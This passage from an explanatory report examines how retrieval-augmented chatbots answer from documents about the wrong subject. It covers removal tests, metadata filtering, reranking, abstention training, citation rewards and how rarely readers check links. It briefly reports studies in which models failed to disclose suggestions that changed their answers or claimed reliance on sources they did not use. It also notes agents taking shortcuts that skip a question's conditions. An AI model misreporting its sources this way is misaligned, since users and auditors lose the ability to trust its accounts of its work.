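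Most evidence on whether models can identify their sources comes from asking them at other times. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B about nine documents per question and asked which one would change its decision most if removed. Its choice matched the removal test on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for a random guess. The removal test may be noisy here. Naphade reports that all the documents together shifted this model's probability of answering "yes" by less than one percentage point on average, so the most influential document may have barely stood out.

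In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a line stating what they had relied on, then checked the line by removing the information and asking again four times. When the information was a user's suggestion, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Nine of them disclosed at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also said it had relied on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

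Training on the results of the removal tests raised the scores of four small open models to between 0.85 and 0.90. So a model can learn to report its sources better, at least for short answers to questions like those in training.

A model's later report of where its answer came from can be more than a guess based on rereading the document. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer simple factual questions, then edited the models' stored state before asking for the source. Removing or replacing the document never changed the report, but copying in the stored state of the question and answer from a run with a different kind of document changed it every time. The report therefore depends on what the model stored while processing the question and answer. Afendulev and colleagues don't conclude that such reports are reliable, since the stored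 state might record only that a suitable document was available, whether or not the model used it.

Asking for sources can also change the answer. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports that one model answered questions about videos less accurately when asked for citations. On documents, hiding the passages to which the OmniTrace system had traced that model's output affected the output 1.7 times as much as hiding the same number of passages the model itself had cited.

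The table compares the three approaches.

| | Remove or change documents | Read attention | Ask the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One or more extra runs per document, or about 32 in total for ContextCite | Almost none | A few extra words |
| Access needed | Control over the documents, and token probabilities for precise scores | The model's internals | None beyond the chat |
| Redundant documents | Each can look unnecessary | Attention may fall on one copy or several | The model may name only one |
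| Documents that work together | Separate scores can mislead | Doesn't show how the model combined them | The model may leave one out |
| Answers the model already knew | A supporting document can score near zero | Attention may be high anyway | The model may credit a document it didn't need |

An outside auditor of a commercial search product usually can't delete one page from the results and rerun the answer, so the choice of test may depend on how much access each one requires.

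### When the model used the wrong document

An answer can pass all three kinds of test and still be about the wrong subject. In the first row of the made-up example, the empagliflozin report has an influence score of 0.85, attention may well be high on the sentence with the 38%, and a chatbot that names the report as its source is correct. If the chatbot had recalled ertugliflozin's correct result from training and cited the right trial, that trial could score near zero. A system that accepted only answers with high influence scores would then accept the answer about the wrong drug and reject the correct one.

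These tests are more useful after a subject check has found a mismatch. If the 38% figure disappears when the auditor removes the report and any copies, the developer can work on finding the right trial or teaching the model to reject the wrong one. The auditor should also read what replaces the figure, since the model may make up evidence instead, as in Caruzzo and colleagues' ablation. If the figure stays, filtering documents won't help.

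An auditor could also change the drug's name in the report to test whether the model checks which drug the report covers. One version would keep "empagliflozin" and the other would say "ertugliflozin" throughout, while the question about ertugliflozin stayed the same. A model that checks the drug should accept the 38% only from the second version. If it answers 38% both times, it is probably ignoring the drug's name. If it rejects the figure both times, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have learned ertugliflozin's real result in training.

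## What lowers the rate, and do readers catch the rest?

The largest measured improvements come from changing the search step, either by matching documents on an exact identifier or by labelling each passage with the company, year or title it belongs to. Instructions to the model help less, and training a model to decline to answer removes many wrong answers but also some right ones. Readers probably catch few of the remaining errors, because they seldom open the links. Most of these studies didn't count retrieval substitution itself, so many of the figures below are for related problems, such as passages from the wrong document or wrong answers of any kind.

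### Filtering by entity, date and version

A metadata filter excludes documents about the wrong subject before the system compares any text. If every trial report in a medical database has a tag naming the drug tested, the system can restrict a search about ertugliflozin to reports tagged with that drug. A report on empagliflozin then can't appear, however similar its text is to the question.

The filter has to run before the search to have this effect. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that systems usually apply it afterwards. A filter applied then can only discard results, so if the top ten passages all concern the wrong drug, nothing is left, even if the right report ranked 11th. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes a company's system that filters by product category before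 it searches, but a category that broad wouldn't separate two diabetes drugs.

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) compared embedding search with an exact match on the company, using 508,714 passages from the risk sections of 5,210 companies' annual reports. For a question about the manufacturing and supply-chain risks that Moderna had disclosed, the top eight passages from embedding search were all about supply chains, but they came from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA. The same question had worked when the collection contained only one month of filings.

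In the alternative system, the model wrote a database query to identify the company, and ordinary code then fetched the text filed under that company's official number. This system passed all 15 attempts on a test of five single-company questions, each asked three times, while embedding search passed 3.

The other 12 attempts cited no correct filing, but they weren't substitutions. They mentioned the right company and topic and made no statement scored as false, so the model evidently didn't present NVIDIA's risks as Moderna's. Amin thinks adding a company filter to the embedding search would very likely fix the problem, but didn't test it. The embedding model was also small and couldn't process the full passages, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

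Amin's exact-matching system used about 4.4 times as many tokens as embedding search over the full set of 20 questions. It also passed only 6 of 15 attempts at counting questions, such as which audit firm serves the most companies, while a system that wrote ordinary database queries passed all 15.

That third system made all six false statements in the study, each time by treating different people with the same surname as one person. It made more of them after Amin gave it a better description of the database, because it began to answer questions it had declined before. Filtering by surname would cause the same mistake, so the label has to identify one person.

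Filters also fail when the labels are missing or don't match the question. A filter for "2024" would select Nvidia's fiscal 2024 report, which covers mostly 2023. A filter for 2015 might exclude a page from 2016 that gives the minimum wage for both years. A strict drug filter would hide trials of related drugs that a doctor might want to see. To avoid this last problem, a system could run the filtered search first and, if it finds nothing, run an unfiltered search and label those results as related. The empty first result would also indicate to the model that the intended source is missing, which the results of an ordinary top-k search never indicate.

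### Adding the subject to each passage

A less strict method is to write the subject into each passage before embedding it. Yousuf and colleagues took 25 annual reports from five technology companies and began each passage with a line giving the company, year, type of report and section heading. They tested the search with 120 questions, and the table gives the results for the more detailed ones. "Right report" means at least one of the top five passages came from the right company and year, and "supporting passage" means at least one supported the correct answer.

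| What the system embedded | Right report, OpenAI model | Supporting passage, OpenAI model | Right report, BGE model | Supporting passage, BGE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 75.0% | 31.7% | 95.0% | 33.3% |
| Subject line, then text | 93.3% | 65.0% | 95.0% | 58.3% |
| Subject line and text separately, vectors added | 83.3% | 60.0% | 95.0% | 51.7% |

The BGE model already found the right report 95% of the time, but the subject line still helped it find the right part. The company and year were the most useful details. Adding the two vectors did slightly worse on these questions but is easier to maintain, because changing a label doesn't require re-embedding the whole text.

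A search counts as a success here if at least one passage comes from the right report, even if the other four come from the wrong company. These results therefore don't measure how many adjacent documents still reached the model.

Reuter and colleagues used a language model to summarize each contract or privacy policy in about 150 characters, then put that summary, rather than a fixed set of labels, before every passage from the document. This takes one extra model call per document. In the Evelozcity example, the summary added the company's name to the clause about independently developed information, and that clause became the top result.

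The summaries roughly halved the share of passages from the wrong document, but 19.3% were still wrong on average. With 300-character summaries, twice the original length, the share of wrong passages rose slightly to 20.6%, and the share of retrieved text that was relevant fell from 11.0% to 8.5%.

Legal experts also helped design more detailed summaries, covering points such as the parties, the exclusions and the duration of the agreement. These weren't better overall than the simple ones. For Evelozcity, the search found the right agreement but returned its opening boilerplate, which doesn't answer the question. Reuter and colleagues suggest that a small embedding model may not be able to represent a dense summary and a passage well in one vector, or that the summary may outweigh the passage.

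Just adding a document's title to each of its passages can help. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asked five models about research papers, identifying each paper only by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. Putting the full title before every passage raised GPT-5's average answer score from 0.47 to 0.61 out of 1. The other models gained between 0.03 and 0.13, although the smallest gain is within the margin of error. The models also declined fewer answerable questions. Unlike the other two studies, this one measured the answers as well as the search.

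All five models did better still when given the full text of 11 papers, including the right one. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the search covered many more papers.

### Keywords and reranking

Combining keyword and embedding search gives exact names more weight. In Reuter and colleagues' system, a keyword weight of 25% helped find slightly more of the relevant text, but a weight of 75% made the system worse at finding it. This is probably because the names are mostly in the summaries, so a match on "Evelozcity" raises the score of every passage from that agreement. That helps the system choose the right agreement but not the right clause within it.

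Reranking had a larger effect in Banerjee and colleagues' tests. They hid a clue in a text of a million characters and counted how many of the top results a system would have to read to be sure of finding it. The count was 307 passages with keyword search, 104 with embedding search and one with a reranker. For questions that needed two clues, the counts were 1,061, 920 and 149.

They also gave four models the same passages in two orders. Putting them in the reranker's order improved accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons, made no difference in three and lowered it in two. Each comparison used only eight questions, so one changed answer moves the score by 12.5 points.

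This reranker scored general relevance. A page about California's minimum wage in 2016 is highly relevant to a question about 2015, so it could still come first. Amiraz and colleagues found that when the right page is missing, a reranker tends to put more distracting passages first.

A reranker could instead compare each passage with the conditions in the question. It would put passages that match every condition first, then those with missing details, and last any with a conflicting date or name. Zyskind's results suggest that current models can usually make such comparisons when asked, but the tests described here don't measure how much this kind of reranking would reduce substitution.

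### Telling the model to check the conditions

The easiest change to make at the answering step is to add an instruction. In the lazy grounding study, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question and its conditions fixed, and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. They tested the instruction on 100 questions from the xbench benchmark, three times each.

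| Measure | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without planted pages | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| Correct with planted pages | 52.0% | 53.7% |
| Gave the neighbouring question's answer | 20.7% | 14.3% |

The 6.4-point fall in adoption has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.0 points, so the true effect could be very small. In 300 runs, the agent gave the neighbouring answer about 19 fewer times but was right only about 5 more times. Most of the avoided substitutions therefore seem to have become other wrong answers or refusals. The published figures don't separate the two, though only refusals would be an improvement for the user.

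The instruction helped most on questions the agent had answered correctly without the planted pages. Adoption fell from 19.3% to 11.4% on those questions and from 23.1% to 19.6% on the others. That makes sense, because an agent that rejects the neighbouring answer still has to find the right one.

### Is there enough information to answer?

A system can also check whether the retrieved text contains enough information before it lets the model answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers mostly at Google, defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text.

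For example, a passage that says Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient for a question about where Bob was born. Likewise, a trial of empagliflozin isn't sufficient for a question about ertugliflozin. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to new questions. But a page with a false answer can count as sufficient, and so might a fragment that mentions only "the treatment group".

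In 93% of 115 test cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified the text as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. The researchers made these cases hard, often by including text that named the right entity but didn't answer the question. An entailment checker that also received the correct answer scored 83%.

If models declined whenever the retrieved text was insufficient, they would also withhold correct answers. Leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they already knew the answer, sometimes the text filled a gap in their knowledge, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

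Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was too low. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of the answers it gave that were correct by up to 10%, depending on the model and the questions. In one case it made no difference. The models in the study are two years old, and newer ones may estimate their confidence better.

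### Wrong answers avoided and right answers withheld

More recent work trains search agents to decline. Because the usual training rewards only correct answers, a guess can only help. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a reward for declining that depends on the question. They first estimated p, the model's chance of answering the question correctly, and then set the basic reward for declining at

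r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If γ is 1, declining pays better than answering whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. If γ is 0.2, the break-even point is about 25%, so the model has more reason to keep searching. The training also adjusts the reward if the model declines much more or less often than expected.

The researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia. The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 questions. The last column compares each method with the first row.

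| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 | n/a |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 | 6.8 |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.5 | 484 | 210 | 306 | 3.3 |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 458 | 159 | 383 | 2.9 |

With γ at 0.2, the model gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. A fixed reward avoided about as many wrong answers but lost 64 right ones. When the researchers skipped an earlier stage of training on worked examples, even a fixed reward of 0.05 made the model decline 99.9% of the time.

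The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0, and a wrong answer does harm c. Moving from no reward to γ = 0.2 avoids 157 wrong answers but loses 23 right ones, so it's worthwhile if c is above about 0.15. Going from there to γ = 1 avoids another 120 wrong answers but loses another 71 right ones, so it's worthwhile only if c is above about 0.6. For trivia, c may be lower than that, but it is probably far above 1 for the veteran with a 60-day deadline to appeal.

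The wrong answers in this test include all kinds of errors, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues don't report how many came from adjacent documents. They also treat every refusal the same in their calculation, although a refusal that offers related information can be much more useful than "I don't know".

### What a good reply looks like

When a system has only an adjacent document, the best reply depends on why the document doesn't match. The table gives a reply for three of the earlier examples.

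| Question and search results | Good reply |
|---|---|
| The user asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The search finds only the 2016 figure. | "I couldn't find the minimum wage for January 1, 2015. On January 1, 2016, it was $10 an hour." |
| The user asks for Nvidia's revenue in 2024. The search finds two financial years that overlap with it. | "Do you mean calendar 2024? Most of it falls in Nvidia's fiscal 2025, when revenue was $130.5 billion. Fiscal 2024 ended in January 2024, with revenue of $60.9 billion." |
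| The user asks whether the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has a criminal record. The search finds articles about another man with that surname. | "I found no reports that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has a criminal record." |

The wage reply states the mismatch before the number, so someone who reads only the first sentence won't leave with the wrong figure. Asking "which year did you mean?" would be pointless because the user already specified the year. A question makes sense for Nvidia because "2024" is ambiguous, and giving both figures may save the user from replying. The MacIsaac reply leaves out the other man.

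### Rewarding good citations

Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding only correct answers barely changed how models cite sources, so several groups have added a separate reward for citations. These methods differ mainly in what they compare the cited source with.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, has a judge model compare each claim with the text cited for it. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and uses an entailment check for the same purpose. It also penalizes excessive citation, because otherwise a model could earn the reward by citing every cell. Like other support checks, these scores don't test whether the source matches the question.

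*ATTRICITE* (2026) compares the source an agent picks with a known right answer. The agent reads a passage from a published paper with a citation missing, searches for the cited work, and earns a reward only if it picks that work, so a paper on a neighbouring topic earns nothing. This method suits the problem of retrieval substitution well, but it works only where someone has already recorded the right source, and it rejects other papers that would have supported the claim equally well.

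The method most like a subject check breaks the question itself into conditions. In *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a complex question into a list of simple facts. An agent satisfies a fact if its answer names the people or things involved, its cited pages support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. If R is the number of facts the agent satisfied divided by the number in the best of several attempts, the reward for a correct answer is

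0.7 + 0.3R.

An agent that answers correctly but satisfies half as many facts as the best attempt would score 0.85. A wrong answer scores 0, however good its citations are.

A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, compared with 18.9% when the reward covered only the answer. On xbench, the scores were 57.7% and 52.0%. The researchers also report that the new reward discouraged agents from taking shortcuts that ignore some of a question's conditions.

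These gains are in accuracy and don't show how often each link led to the right page. The judge checks every fact against all the cited pages together, so an agent could attach the right page to the wrong sentence and still earn the full reward. Training against substitution might need questions for which only an adjacent document is available, with a reward for pointing out the mismatch.

### Do readers notice?

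According to Seo and colleagues, users treat citations as evidence that an answer rests on real sources but rarely check the cited pages. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

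These figures count visits, so more than 1% of people opened a link at some point, and people may check more often when an answer matters to them. But unless readers click the summary's links more often when the answer is substituted, they can catch at most about 1% of substitutions by following those links.

Simply seeing links may also make people less cautious. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A citation to the wrong drug's trial looks much more relevant than a random one, so it would probably reassure readers at least as much.

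Opening the link may not expose the mistake either, because a reader who looks for "38%" in the empagliflozin report will find it. Some links jump past the title to the relevant passage, and the two drugs' names are easy to confuse, especially if the reader has only just heard of one of them.

A reader can catch most of these errors by checking the subject before the number:

1. Reread your question and pick out the details that could change the answer, such as the name, date, place or version.
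2. Open the link and go to the top of the page. Compare the title and date with those details.
3. Search the page for the exact name in your question. If it isn't there, try other names for the same thing, such as a drug's brand name.
4. Find the sentence with the answer and work out what it describes. A page about the right drug may be quoting a result for another one.
5. If anything doesn't match, search for the exact name and condition yourself, or ask the chatbot for a source about that subject.

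For the ertugliflozin answer, the second step is enough, because the report's title names the other drug.
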